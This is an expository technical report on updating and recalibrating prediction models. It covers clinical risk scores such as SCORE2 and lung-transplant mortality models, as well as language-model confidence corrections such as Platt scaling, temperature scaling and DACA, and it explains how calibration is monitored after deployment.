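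One of the examples is a model with seven coefficients that predicts whether a man's prostate cancer is indolent, meaning unlikely to cause harm. The cancer was indolent in 20% of the model's original patients but in 49% of 278 men whose cancer was found through screening. Step 2 gave a statistic of 326 on 8 degrees of freedom, so the original model clearly needed an update. Step 3 gave 7.3 on 7 degrees of freedom, about what chance would produce, so the researchers updated only the intercept. Refitting would have made predictions for new patients too extreme, with an estimated slope of 0.86.

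Large samples can lead to refitting even when it brings little benefit, because significance tests can detect real differences that are too small to matter. For a model that predicted death after brain injury, all three tests were significant in a sample of 822 patients, but refitting raised the C-statistic only from 0.84 to 0.85.

The choice can also depend on chance. *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI* (Al-Farra, de Mol and colleagues, 2021) applied closed testing to two models of death after heart-valve replacement, using 6,177 Dutch patients, of whom 280 died. For the FRANCE-2 model, the procedure selected a new intercept. Across 1,000 random resamples of the same patients, it selected a new intercept in 339, a new intercept and slope in 33 and refitting in 628. Resampling exaggerates the instability because it repeats some patients, which makes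 chance patterns look stronger, but 280 deaths were evidently too few to settle the choice.

The procedure assumes that the new cases are a random and representative sample of those the model will face. If a company grades only the answers that customers complain about, the tests may strongly support the wrong correction. Refitting the model also requires every patient's risk factors. An AI developer can't refit a language model this way, but could follow the same steps with Platt scaling as the most flexible option.

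### Quarterly updates of a lung-transplant model

In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) compared all these strategies on the same patients. Their model predicted death within a year of a lung transplant. They built it on 2,853 American patients from 2007 to 2009, of whom 17.8% died, and applied it to 10,948 patients from 2010 to 2015, of whom 13.2% died. They updated the model on each quarter's patients (about 456, of whom about 60 died) and tested it on the next quarter's.

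They also repeated the quarterly updates with a longer data window, using the latest two years of patients each time.

| Update | Brier score, one quarter of data | AUROC, one quarter | Slope, one quarter | Brier score, two years of data | Slope, two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 | 0.118 | 0.79 |
| Intercept | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 | 0.113 | 0.80 |
| Intercept and slope | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 | 0.113 | 0.92 |
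| Closed testing | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.12 | 0.114 | 0.64 |
| Refitting | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 | 0.113 | 0.76 |

With one quarter of data, refitting was no better than leaving the model unchanged. A calibration slope of 0.02 means that if one patient's predicted odds of dying were ten times another's, the actual odds were only about 5% higher. The coefficients fitted to some quarters were probably so extreme that the predictions were far too confident.

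The rough formula for the Brier score explains most of this. Re-estimating 15 numbers on 456 patients should add about 0.004 to the score, which cancels most of the 0.005 improvement from correcting the average. Re-estimating a single number adds only 0.0003. With two years of data, or about 3,650 patients, the increase from refitting falls to 0.0005, and refitting did only as well as the simpler updates. Its AUROC of 0.602 was no improvement on the original model's 0.603.

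Updating the slope as well as the intercept helped little with one quarter's data. An AUROC of 0.60 suggests that the patients' logits had a standard deviation of about 0.4, which gives the updated slope a standard error of about 0.35. The original slope was only 0.21 too low, which is less than that standard error, so updating it could hardly improve it.

Closed testing did worse than updating the intercept every time. Over 24 quarters, it led to no update 12 times, a new intercept 3 times, a new intercept and slope 4 times, and refitting the whole model 5 times. The refits are probably why it did worse. When the researchers updated every two quarters instead, closed testing never led to refitting, and the slope was 0.75. Leaving the model unchanged in 12 quarters may also have been a mistake, because a change in the average is hard to detect with a test that covers 15 numbers at once.

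The study's design favours frequent updating in one respect. It updated the model on one quarter's patients and tested it on the next quarter's, but a real transplant service would have to wait a year to know which patients had survived.

### Updating a model that has not drifted

In *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, Tanner, Keogh and colleagues (2023) simulated patients so that they could control what changed. They built each original model on 10,000 people with an event rate of 5% a year, then updated it every quarter for a year. They repeated this 600 times for each scenario.

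Every kind of update improved calibration when the event rate rose to 8% or fell to 2%, but made it worse than leaving the model alone when the rate stayed constant. The original models were fitted to roughly 500 events each, which gives the average a standard error of about 0.045 logits. A quarter's new data contained about 125 events in one version of the simulation and about 25 in another, for standard errors of about 0.09 and 0.2. When the rate stayed constant, each update therefore replaced a good estimate with a less precise one.

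This is a good reason to measure a model's performance on new data before updating it, as Debray and colleagues advise.

Larger updates worked better when the relation between cases and outcomes changed. In one scenario, a new treatment became available to more and more patients. A new intercept couldn't represent who had received it, so refitted models were better calibrated and ranked patients better. But in a version with fewer events, where the treatment also went to people with a rare condition, the researchers could refit the model in only 5% to 32% of the simulated datasets, because the others had too few events of the right kind.

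An update can also fit a temporary change. Tanner and colleagues applied these methods to a model of COVID-19 deaths, using the records of a million British patients. They fitted a new intercept on data from August to October 2020, when few people were dying of COVID-19, and tested the updated model on the following winter. More than 20 times as many people died as it predicted. The original model, built during the first wave, underestimated deaths by a factor of less than two.

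### Why the two fields start with different numbers

Epidemiologists usually start with the intercept because outcome rates often differ between populations, and a new average takes the least data to estimate. Updating the intercept is a sensible default, but it was not enough for the American scores in the Kailuan study.

Machine-learning researchers start with the slope partly because they developed their methods for classifiers with many options. Adding the same constant to every option's logit cancels out, while adding a different constant to each can change the answer. Dividing all the logits by a temperature can't change the answer, so it can't lower accuracy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) emphasises this advantage. Researchers also usually test the correction on questions from the same benchmark, where there is no reason to expect the average to change.

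The argument about accuracy doesn't apply when a language model outputs one probability that its answer is correct, because an intercept then changes the confidence but not the answer. Some researchers already treat the two cases differently. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026), for example, uses temperature scaling for image classifiers and Platt scaling for language tasks.

Leaving out the intercept can leave stated confidence poorly calibrated. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) fitted both corrections on half of each benchmark and tested them on the other half. The table gives the ECE in percentage points.

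| Model and benchmark | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 56.8 | 30.2 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, NQOpen | 55.5 | 30.4 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, NQOpen | 50.7 | 24.5 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 17.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

In the first three rows, the models were very confident but apparently right less than half the time, and temperature scaling cannot move a confidence from above 50% to below it. If about 20% of the answers were right and the temperature had moved every confidence close to 50%, the error would be about 30 points. On MMLU, where the original error was much smaller, the two corrections did about equally well. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) also found that temperature scaling could do worse than Platt scaling, with an ECE up to 19 points higher.

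But the correction that works best on a benchmark may not work best elsewhere. When a developer fits Platt scaling on a benchmark, the best-fitting intercept makes average confidence exactly equal to accuracy on that benchmark.

An intercept fitted on a benchmark may reflect the model's accuracy on that benchmark, and accuracy may be what changes most often in deployment. These studies don't test this directly, but it is plausible and would explain why Platt maps borrowed from another domain did harm more often than borrowed temperatures in Afrin and Shihab's audit. A temperature fitted on all the other domains together lowered the average Brier score by 0.163, almost as much as one fitted on graded answers from the target domain.

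In *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, Öhman and Koufakou (2026) trained models to detect five emotions in Reddit comments, film subtitles or social media posts, then tested each on the other two sources. The transferred models' Brier scores were on average 0.112 worse than those of models trained on the target source. Fitting a new intercept on labelled target texts reduced this gap to 0.031, and fitting a slope as well reduced it only to 0.029. Öhman and Koufakou recommend starting with the intercept.

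Updating the intercept was less effective for some pairs of training and target data. It removed nearly all of the gap when a model trained on social media posts classified Reddit comments, but left a gap of 0.081 when one trained on subtitles classified social media posts. About 50 labels were nearly as good as the full set for film subtitles, but rare emotions on Reddit needed more because small samples often contained no examples of them.

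These classifiers predict whether a text expresses an emotion, not whether their own answer is right, so they are an imperfect parallel for confidence. Temperatures don't always transfer well either. Jin and colleagues, for example, found values of 2.2 and 0.53 for the same model on different tasks. A temperature also partly reflects the model's accuracy on the benchmark, since easy questions make high confidence look justified.

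If the inference is right, developers should fit both the slope and the intercept on the benchmark, then keep the slope and estimate a new intercept from about 100 graded answers in deployment. Ordinary temperature scaling instead fits only the slope and holds the intercept at zero, so any error in average confidence distorts the slope.

### Combining benchmark and local data

A developer doesn't have to choose between the benchmark's correction and a noisy local one. A weighted average of the two intercepts is

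a = w·a(local) + (1 − w)·a(benchmark), with w = τ²/(τ² + SE²).

Here τ is the typical difference between the right intercepts in two settings, and SE is the local estimate's standard error. The more local data the developer has, the closer w is to 1.

Suppose the benchmark map predicts 80% accuracy and τ is 0.5 logits. If 10 of 16 local answers are right, w is about 0.48 and the combined estimate is 72%. If 62 of 100 are right, w is about 0.86 and the estimate is 65%. Choosing τ is difficult. A developer who has moved the system to several settings before can estimate it from those moves, but one who hasn't must guess.

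Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (2017), in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, updated a model that predicts how early pregnancies of unknown location will turn out. The original model was built on data from only 197 women. They first recalibrated it, then re-estimated its coefficients with a penalty for moving away from the recalibrated values. They chose the penalty size that gave the best predictions for patients left out of the fitting. This produced better calibration than refitting without a penalty.

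Tanner and colleagues used a Bayesian version, which starts from the previous quarter's estimates and adjusts them according to the strength of the new evidence. It did best in most of their simulations, including those with too few events for refitting. It was less reliable on the real COVID-19 records, where its C-index after the first update was 0.76, compared with 0.92 for the original model. A single update there took 12 to 24 hours.

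AI researchers have begun to use similar methods. *BetaConform* estimates how accurate a group of AI judges will be on a new dataset by combining a few graded examples with information from public datasets. *BUDDY* (2026) corrects individual confidences, using a large benchmark collection and a small graded sample from deployment. It first fits several calibration maps on the benchmark data and combines them. It then fits a separate temperature for each group of questions, because a model may be overconfident on one group and underconfident on another. Finally, it adjusts the result for deployment by giving more weight to examples that resemble deployment questions. On both multiple-choice and open-ended questions, it was consistently better calibrated than the methods it was compared with.

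BUDDY assumes that the benchmark and deployment involve the same task and that their questions partly overlap. If a company's users ask about its own products and the benchmark contains nothing similar, BUDDY has no relevant benchmark examples to weight more heavily. The covariate correction in Afrin and Shihab's audit failed because of the same lack of overlap.

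## What can be corrected without individual outcomes

All of these updates need graded answers from deployment. A developer who has just launched a product may have none, but will soon have thousands of ungraded answers, each with a confidence attached. These show what users ask and how confident the model is. They may also help correct that confidence, but only if the developer is willing to make certain assumptions.

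### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Afrin and Shihab prove that ungraded answers alone can't guarantee calibration. Suppose there are two targets in which every question and every confidence is the same, but a quarter of the answers are correct in target A and three quarters in target B. Without outcomes the targets look identical, so any method must produce the same corrected confidence q for both. Its error is |q − 1/4| in target A and |q − 3/4| in target B. These errors add to at least 1/2, so at least one is 1/4 or more.

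The safest choice is 50%, which is wrong by 25 points in both targets. Collecting more ungraded answers or using a better algorithm doesn't help. Any correction made without outcomes therefore has to assume something about how the source and target differ, and it can make calibration worse if the assumption is false.

### Reweighting the benchmark

Under covariate shift, users ask a different mix of questions, but each question has the same chance of a correct answer as before. The developer can then reuse the benchmark's graded answers by giving each one the weight

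w(x) = P(x in target) / P(x in source),

which measures how much more common a question like x is in deployment than on the benchmark. Let L(x) be the average loss on question x, for example its average squared error. Then

average loss in target = Σ P(x in target)·L(x) = Σ P(x in source)·w(x)·L(x).

The right-hand side is a weighted average over the benchmark. The equation holds only if L(x) is the same in both settings, which follows from the covariate-shift assumption. If L(x) is the same, the calibration map with the lowest weighted loss on the benchmark also has the lowest loss in deployment.

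The earlier system was right on 90% of the history questions and 70% of the arithmetic questions it answered with 80% confidence. The benchmark had equal numbers of both, but nine in ten deployment questions are arithmetic. Dividing each subject's share in deployment by its share in the benchmark gives history answers a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and arithmetic answers a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The weighted accuracy is 0.5 × 0.2 × 90% + 0.5 × 1.8 × 70% = 72%, which is the correct figure for deployment and requires no graded deployment answers.

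The method fails if users also ask about law and the benchmark has no law questions. The weight would require dividing by zero, and reweighting the history and arithmetic answers can't measure the model's accuracy on law. The method is nearly as unreliable when the benchmark has only a few questions of a type that is common in deployment. If a type makes up 1% of a 1,000-question benchmark and half of deployment, those ten questions each get a weight of 50. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is then about 40, so the 1,000 graded answers give an estimate only about as precise as 40 answers sampled from deployment would.

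In practice, developers have to estimate the weights, which they can do by training a classifier to tell benchmark questions from deployment questions. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of each and gives a question a 90% chance of coming from deployment, that question's weight is 0.9/0.1 = 9.

### Estimating the new accuracy from the scores

Under label shift, the share of correct answers changes, but correct answers look the same as before and so do wrong ones. The right correction is then a new intercept, as shown earlier:

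new odds = old odds × (target accuracy odds / source accuracy odds).

Suppose accuracy was 70% in the source and is 50% in the target. The odds of a correct answer fall from 2.33 to 1, so the correction multiplies all odds by 0.43. A confidence of 0.80 has odds of 4, which become 1.71, or a confidence of 0.63. On the logit scale, the correction lowers the intercept by 0.85.

A developer without outcomes doesn't know that the target accuracy is 50%. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) proposed a way to estimate it from the scores alone, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*:

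1. Start by guessing that the target accuracy equals the source accuracy.
2. Correct every target confidence for the current guess, using the formula above.
3. Take the average corrected confidence as the new guess.
4. Go back to the original confidences and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

For example, suppose a calibrated system gives 60% of its source answers a confidence of 0.9 and the rest 0.4, for an accuracy of 70%. In the target, only 49% of answers get 0.9. The method's successive estimates of target accuracy are 70%, 64%, 60%, 57% and 55%, eventually settling at about 50%. The method attributes the drop in high confidences to a drop in correct answers, which is right under label shift.

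Confidence scores can occasionally rule out label shift even when the answers haven't been graded. In this example, 77% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones have a confidence of 0.9. If only the proportion of correct answers changed, the share of all answers at 0.9 would stay between 20% and 77%. A share outside that range would mean that something else had changed, but a share inside it wouldn't confirm label shift.

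Language models often violate the assumption, because their confidence may not fall when questions get harder. GPT-4o, for example, was more confident on the logic puzzles described earlier than on the reading questions, although it got far fewer of them right. If a developer moved from the reading questions to the puzzles, the method would probably give a higher accuracy estimate because confidence rose.

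### Controlled shifts and real ones

Afrin and Shihab tested both corrections in simulations based on the scores of 12 AI judges. They generated the outcomes themselves to control what changed between source and target. The table gives the average Brier score in the target. The first column of results shows Platt scaling fitted on the source, with no correction for the shift. For the last column, they supplied the true weights or the true accuracy.

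| Simulated shift | Platt scaling alone | With estimated correction | With true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong covariate shift | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Mild covariate shift | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Label shift | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Conditional shift | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |

The researchers designed the strong covariate shift to ensure that weighting would matter. Answers with low scores were right 75% of the time and answers with high scores 25%, a pattern that Platt scaling can fit only with a negative slope. The source had mostly high scores and the target mostly low ones, so the unweighted map fitted the wrong part of the pattern. Weighting removed nearly all of the avoidable error, but the result was still slightly worse than the 0.25 that a judge would get by always answering 50%. The test shows that the weighting worked as intended, but it doesn't show that developers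 can expect a similar gain.

The assumption also held under a mild covariate shift, but weighting changed nothing because Platt scaling already fitted well across the whole range of scores. Accuracy depended only on the score in these simulations, so they don't cover cases like the history and arithmetic example, where two kinds of question share the same confidence value and weighting can help more.

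For label shift, the researchers cut the share of correct answers by 25 percentage points. Correcting with an estimate of the new accuracy, based on the scores, gave only about a third of the improvement that came from using the true accuracy. For conditional shift, they kept the scores the same but reversed how they related to correctness, so that an answer with a 70% chance of being correct now had a 30% chance. No correction helped, as the impossibility result suggests.

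On the 448 real changes of task, weighting left the Brier score at 0.362, the same as with Platt scaling alone. The classifier used to compute the weights could distinguish source questions from target questions almost perfectly by their words. Every source question looked about equally unlike the target, so the weights were nearly equal. The effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24, which would normally be reassuring, but a developer who checked only that number would have missed that the two sets of questions hardly overlapped. The researchers limit this finding to the way they represented the texts, and a representation based on difficulty instead of vocabulary might reveal more overlap.

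Adding the label-shift correction to the Platt maps raised the share of transfers with a worse Brier score than the judge's raw scores from 34% to 49% (95% interval 33% to 64%). With answers from a second model, the share rose from 24% to 59%. The shifts were evidently not pure label shift, but the correction also used only 16 scores from each target, and the judges' scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

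A developer with no graded answers from the target domain would have done better using the single temperature fitted on all the other domains than using the target's ungraded answers.

### Borrowing confidence from the pre-trained model

Other methods use ungraded answers more successfully by adding information from other sources. *Thermometer* and few-shot recalibration, described earlier, learn from graded answers on other tasks. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model instead.

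Developers first pre-train a language model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers people like. Pre-trained models are often fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but post-training tends to make them overconfident. Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA) is a method for correcting this overconfidence with ungraded questions. It has both versions of the model answer the same questions, keeps only those on which they choose the same option, and then finds the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the pre-trained model's.

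Questions on which the two models disagree have to be excluded when fitting the temperature, because the pre-trained model's confidence applies to its own answer, not the post-trained model's. Suppose there are two options, the post-trained model chooses A, and the pre-trained model gives A only 40%. No temperature can bring the post-trained model's confidence in A below 50%, so the best fit for this question is an infinite temperature. Enough such questions would make the post-trained model badly underconfident, although it is usually the more accurate model.

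The next table gives the average ECE across the 57 subjects of MMLU, in percentage points. The last column is for ordinary temperature scaling, which needs the correct answers.

| Model | Uncorrected | DACA | Temperature scaling with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.4 | 8.4 | 8.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.7 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 16.2 | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 12.9 | 7.8 | 8.4 |

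DACA did about as well as ordinary temperature scaling, which had access to the answers, but the comparison was somewhat tilted in DACA's favor. The researchers fitted a separate temperature for each subject on a small set of questions, and ordinary temperature scaling performs worst on small samples.

The pre-trained model need not be an earlier version of the model being corrected. OpenAI doesn't release a pre-trained GPT-4o, so Luo and colleagues used three much smaller models from other companies. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 21.2 points to between 7.0 and 8.0. The best-calibrated small model produced the best result, as expected if DACA passes on that model's calibration. For open-ended questions, the researchers asked both models whether a given answer was correct and compared their probabilities of "yes". This cut Qwen2.5-32B's ECE from 31.0 to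 5.2 points on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions.

DACA avoids the impossibility result by assuming that the pre-trained model is calibrated on the target data. This assumption is more plausible than pure label shift for ordinary exam questions, but it can fail when the relevant facts have changed since pre-training. If a library's developers rename a function, the pre-trained and post-trained models will probably agree on the old name, and DACA will leave the confidence high.

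Agreement also makes an answer more likely to be right. If the pre-trained model assigns an answer a 60% probability and a better model independently picks it too, its chance of being correct is probably above 60%. DACA may therefore set confidence too low on questions where the models agree. It then applies the same temperature to questions where they disagree, on which the post-trained model is probably less accurate, so the two errors may partly cancel, and the good results suggest that they often do.

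### Heart-disease scores corrected from regional totals

Often only the total number of outcomes is available, not the outcome of each case. Most countries can estimate how many people have heart attacks each year, but few can link those heart attacks to individuals' earlier blood pressure and cholesterol.

Van Daalen and colleagues describe two ways to use such totals. One replaces the baseline survival and average risk factors, as early adaptations of the Framingham score did. The other is a regression across groups, usually age groups. The epidemiologist converts each group's yearly event rate into an expected ten-year risk, calculates the risk that the original score gives the group's average member, and fits a line relating the two.

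Suppose the score predicts a risk of 4% for the average 50-year-old and 16% for the average 70-year-old, but the region's event rates imply 8% and 20%. On the logit scale, the line that maps the predicted risks to the implied ones has an intercept of −0.23 and a slope of 0.69. It corrects a predicted risk of 10% to about 15%.

Totals for several age groups can therefore correct the spread of the predictions as well as their average. But the slope comes entirely from differences between age groups, and the correction applies it to every other factor in the score too. For example, if smoking doubled the odds of an event in the original score, it raises them by only 62% in the corrected score, even though the totals contain no information about smokers.

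Kaptoge, Pennells and colleagues (2019), in *World Health Organization cardiovascular disease risk charts*, used regional statistics to adapt one set of relative risks to 21 regions of the world. They estimated the relative risks from 376,177 people in 85 cohorts, about nine in ten of them in Europe or North America. They then recalibrated the model for each region using international estimates of average risk factors and yearly rates of heart attack and stroke, by age and sex. They recalibrated heart attack and stroke risks separately, because the balance between the two varies by region, and then combined them. The estimated ten-year cardiovascular risk for a 60-year-old male smoker with the same blood pressure and cholesterol level is 11% in Andean Latin America and 30% in central Asia.

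The European score SCORE2 needed an extra step, because many countries have reliable figures only for deaths. The SCORE2 working group and ESC Cardiovascular risk collaboration describe it in *SCORE2 risk prediction algorithms* (2021):

1. They estimated relative risks from 677,684 people in 45 cohorts.
2. They sorted countries into four regions by their death rate from cardiovascular disease.
3. They multiplied each region's death rates by the number of events, fatal or not, per death. These multipliers came from registries and cohorts covering 10.8 million people, and varied by age, sex and region.
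4. They recalibrated the score to the resulting event rates and to each region's average risk factors.

A 50-year-old male smoker with the same blood pressure and cholesterol has a ten-year risk of 5.9% in the lowest-risk region and 14.0% in the highest. The researchers had no suitable data on non-fatal events for the highest-risk region, so they used the multipliers from the region with the next-highest risk.

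### How well the totals have been checked

Both projects assume that relative risks carry over, and some evidence supports this. Kaptoge and colleagues built a model directly from Asian and Pacific cohorts, and its relative risks were broadly similar to those in the WHO model. It also ranked people almost equally well.

There is less evidence on calibration. Kaptoge and colleagues compared their predictions with the same international estimates they used for recalibration, which shows only that the procedure worked. They checked predictions against individual outcomes in only one nationally representative cohort, in New Zealand, where the agreement was good. SCORE2's predictions matched event rates from national registries in western Europe, but the researchers checked its calibration on individuals only in British health records, which had also supplied some of the multipliers. *Prediction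 of individual lifetime cardiovascular risk* describes a related model, recalibrated to the same four regions, that was well calibrated in British and Dutch records. Both countries are in the lowest-risk region and have good statistics.

The SCORE2 researchers had outcome data for 24 other cohorts and chose not to test calibration on them. Cohort members are often healthier than the general population or joined many years ago, so a score that is right for today's population should look wrong for them. Van Daalen and colleagues agree that such a test is informative only in a representative sample. This is a good reason not to test every score on whatever local cohort exists, but it also means that an error in a region's totals would probably go unnoticed.

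The totals could well be wrong in places. Kaptoge and colleagues acknowledge that the international estimates often rest on little or no data from the countries themselves. Their event rates probably include some second heart attacks, which would make predictions too high for healthy people, and some people already taking preventive drugs, which would make predictions too low for untreated people. *Regional variations in cardiovascular risk predictions* applied the WHO model and the Framingham score to the same 86,430 people in 53 countries. Their average risk was 7.8% by the WHO model and 12.4% by Framingham. The surveys didn't follow people over time, so they can't show which figure is more accurate.

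Totals also can't show that a score ranks people badly within a group. *Development and validation of two SCORE-based cardiovascular risk prediction models* (Tillmann, Läll and colleagues, 2020) used individual outcomes for 14,598 people in Russia, Poland and the Czech Republic to re-estimate the coefficients of the older SCORE model and refine how it handled smoking and cholesterol. The C-statistic rose from 0.783 to 0.818 in the same people, and from 0.832 to 0.851 in a separate Estonian sample. The gain in Estonia is the fairer measure, and it is small, so having only totals may make ranking only slightly worse for heart disease.

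### Knowing how many answers were right, but not which

An AI developer is in a similar position when a client reports an overall error rate, or when a test returns a total score without marking individual answers. The developer can then choose the intercept a that makes the average corrected confidence equal the known accuracy:

(1/n) · Σ p′ᵢ = known accuracy, where logit(p′ᵢ) = a + logit(pᵢ).

This corrects the average exactly and, under pure label shift, corrects everything.

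Knowing only the total number of correct answers helps much less if something other than the average has changed. The earlier judge, which gave half its answers 25% confidence and half 75%, could be perfectly calibrated or have the two accuracies reversed, and half of all its answers would be correct either way. By the same reasoning as in the impossibility proof, any method given only this total must be wrong by at least 25 points on average in one of the two cases.

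Separate accuracy figures for each group of questions are more useful. With one figure for logic puzzles and another for reading questions, a developer could lower GPT-4o's logits by about 2.4 on the puzzles and raise them by about 1.3 on the reading questions. These shifts would also give most reading answers higher confidence than most puzzle answers, which can improve the ranking between tasks, though not within one.

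Few companies have reliable totals, because customers report only some of the mistakes they notice. A developer could estimate the total using multipliers like SCORE2's. Suppose the developer grades a sample of one client's answers and finds eight wrong answers for every complaint. If a second client has 25 complaints about 1,000 answers, the developer can estimate that 200 were wrong and set the average confidence to 80%. This assumes that both clients' customers are equally likely to notice a mistake and complain about it. They probably wouldn't be if one client's customers were doctors and the other's were patients.

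## Monitoring calibration after deployment

A calibration monitor compares the probabilities a system gave with what happened afterwards. Complaints and totals can help, but monitoring mostly requires knowing whether each answer was correct or each patient had the predicted event. These outcomes may be known late or for only some cases, and people may have changed them by acting on the prediction.

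### Late and missing outcomes

Nobody can fully check a ten-year heart-disease score launched today until 2036. A hospital can count first-year events instead, but there are few of them. If the ten-year risk is 5% and events occur at a constant rate, the one-year risk is about 0.5%, so the hospital would have to follow about 39,000 people for a year to see the 200 events needed for a calibration curve. The score could also be accurate for the first year but inaccurate after that.

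Some outcomes are known sooner than others. For the four hospital systems that Kopanitsa followed, staff usually knew within one to three days whether a patient had moved to intensive care, but a confirmed outpatient diagnosis took two to eight weeks. A developer can grade an arithmetic answer immediately, but may wait months to learn whether a sales forecast was right.

Selective checking is harder to deal with than delay. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers at 80% confidence and 800 are right. Users check 100 of the 200 wrong answers, because many of them look odd, but only 80 of the 800 right ones. Accuracy among the checked answers is 44%, so a calibrated system looks 36 points overconfident.

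Medical statisticians have studied this since the 1980s under the name verification bias, because a test result often influences which patients get a biopsy to confirm it. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, list other ways a hospital's data can mislead. For example, doctors may consult an algorithm only about difficult patients, or only about patients they expect it to work well for.

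Selective checking distorts calibration measurements less when the selection depends only on the model's confidence. A company that reviews every answer below 70% confidence measures accuracy correctly at each confidence level it reviews, but it learns nothing about answers above 70%.

### Predictions that change their own outcomes

A correct prediction looks like a false alarm if it prompts a treatment that prevents the event, as with the sepsis warnings described earlier. *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) points out that the better a model and its treatments work, the faster the model will seem to deteriorate.

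In the next table, a score correctly predicts the risk without treatment. Doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, and the treatment prevents half of the events.

| Patients | Predicted risk | Events without treatment | Events recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at low risk | 5% | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000 at high risk | 30% | 300 | 150 |
| All 2,000 | 17.5% | 350 | 200 |

The observed-to-expected ratio is 200/350, or 0.57, and the calibration slope is 0.58. An analyst who ignored the treatment would conclude that the score overestimates risk and that its predictions are too extreme.

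Suppose the analyst recalibrates the score on these records, and the predicted risk for the high-risk patients falls to 15%. That is below the treatment threshold, so doctors stop treating them, and the next year 300 of them have the event instead of 150. The score now underestimates their risk by half. Another update would restore the 30%, and treatment would resume, starting the cycle again.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, prove that repeated updates of this kind can end up alternating permanently between two values. They compare this to flu vaccination. If a campaign succeeds, flu looks like a small risk in the next year's data, and someone might conclude that nobody needs the vaccine.

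Updates can also settle on one value. Suppose a patient's risk is 40% without treatment, and doctors treat more intensively when the score is higher, so that the actual risk is 40% × (1 − score). Successive scores are 40%, 24%, 30% and 28%, and they eventually settle at about 29%. The final score is calibrated, but only for patients whom doctors treat as 29% risks. It doesn't measure the risk without treatment, which a doctor usually needs to know when deciding whether to treat.

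*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple case in which doctors had treated everyone or no one, then began to treat patients according to whether a model's prediction crossed a threshold. It proves that if the model is calibrated both before and after this change, then treatment changed only for patients on whom it has no effect. In this setting, unchanged calibration is therefore a bad sign for a tool meant to prompt effective treatment.

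Feedback can also make a harmful prediction come true. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical rule that denies patients a machine that oxygenates the blood if their predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A patient with a predicted chance of 9% doesn't get the machine and dies. After enough such deaths, an updated model predicts a 0% chance for similar patients, even if the machine has improved and could now save some of them.

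When a system's confidence determines which answers people review, their corrections can distort measurements of its calibration. Suppose a company sends answers with 50% confidence to human reviewers. Of 100 such answers, 50 are right, and the reviewers correct 40 of the other 50. If the company logs only the final versions, 90 of the 100 are right and the system looks underconfident. A calibration map fitted to this log would raise 50% to 90%, and similar answers would then skip review. The company can avoid this by grading the system's original answers.

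### Obtaining reliable outcomes

The simplest remedy for selective checking is to grade a random sample of answers, whatever their confidence and whether or not anyone complained. The company can sample some kinds of answers more heavily if it records each answer's chance of selection. Suppose reviewers already check all 2,000 answers below 70% confidence and find 1,100 right. They add a random 2% of the other 8,000 answers, which is 160 answers, and find 144 right. Each sampled answer represents 50, so an estimated 1,100 + 50 × 144 = 8,300 of the 10,000 answers are correct, or 83%. Pooling the checked answers without this weighting would give 58%.

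To account for feedback, a hospital needs to record who received treatment and when, so that it can check the score on untreated patients, whose outcomes the treatment didn't affect. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that this works if, among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. In the earlier example, if 200 of the high-risk patients went untreated for reasons such as a missed appointment, about 60 would have the event, which matches the predicted 30%.

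Doctors usually have good reasons for withholding treatment, such as a patient who looks healthier than the score suggests. The untreated patients would then have fewer events than predicted, even if the score is correct. But if this bias stays constant, it cancels when months are compared, so a monitor can still detect a change. Similarly, user complaints are a poor measure of accuracy, but a sudden rise in complaints per thousand answers deserves an investigation.

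Monitoring a score using only untreated patients works poorly when few high-risk patients go untreated. In simulations where doctors treated almost everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, Feng and colleagues found that their monitor took much longer to detect changes concentrated among high-risk patients. One solution, which Liley and colleagues also suggest, is to withhold the score for a random group of patients, where this is ethical, so that it doesn't influence their data. Few hospitals would want to withhold sepsis warnings, so the method suits scores whose benefit is still in doubt.

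Balcarcel and colleagues recommend randomising whole wards or hospitals to work with or without the model, then comparing how their patients fare. Such a trial shows whether the model helps, which is the more important question, but it can take years, and by then the model may be out of date.

AI developers also need written rules for what counts as correct. Suppose graders find 74% of answers entirely right and another 10% right apart from a minor slip. A system whose confidence averages 80% is overconfident under a strict rule and underconfident under a lenient one. If graders switch rules, measured calibration will change even if the system hasn't. Graders should also work without seeing the system's confidence, because it might sway them.

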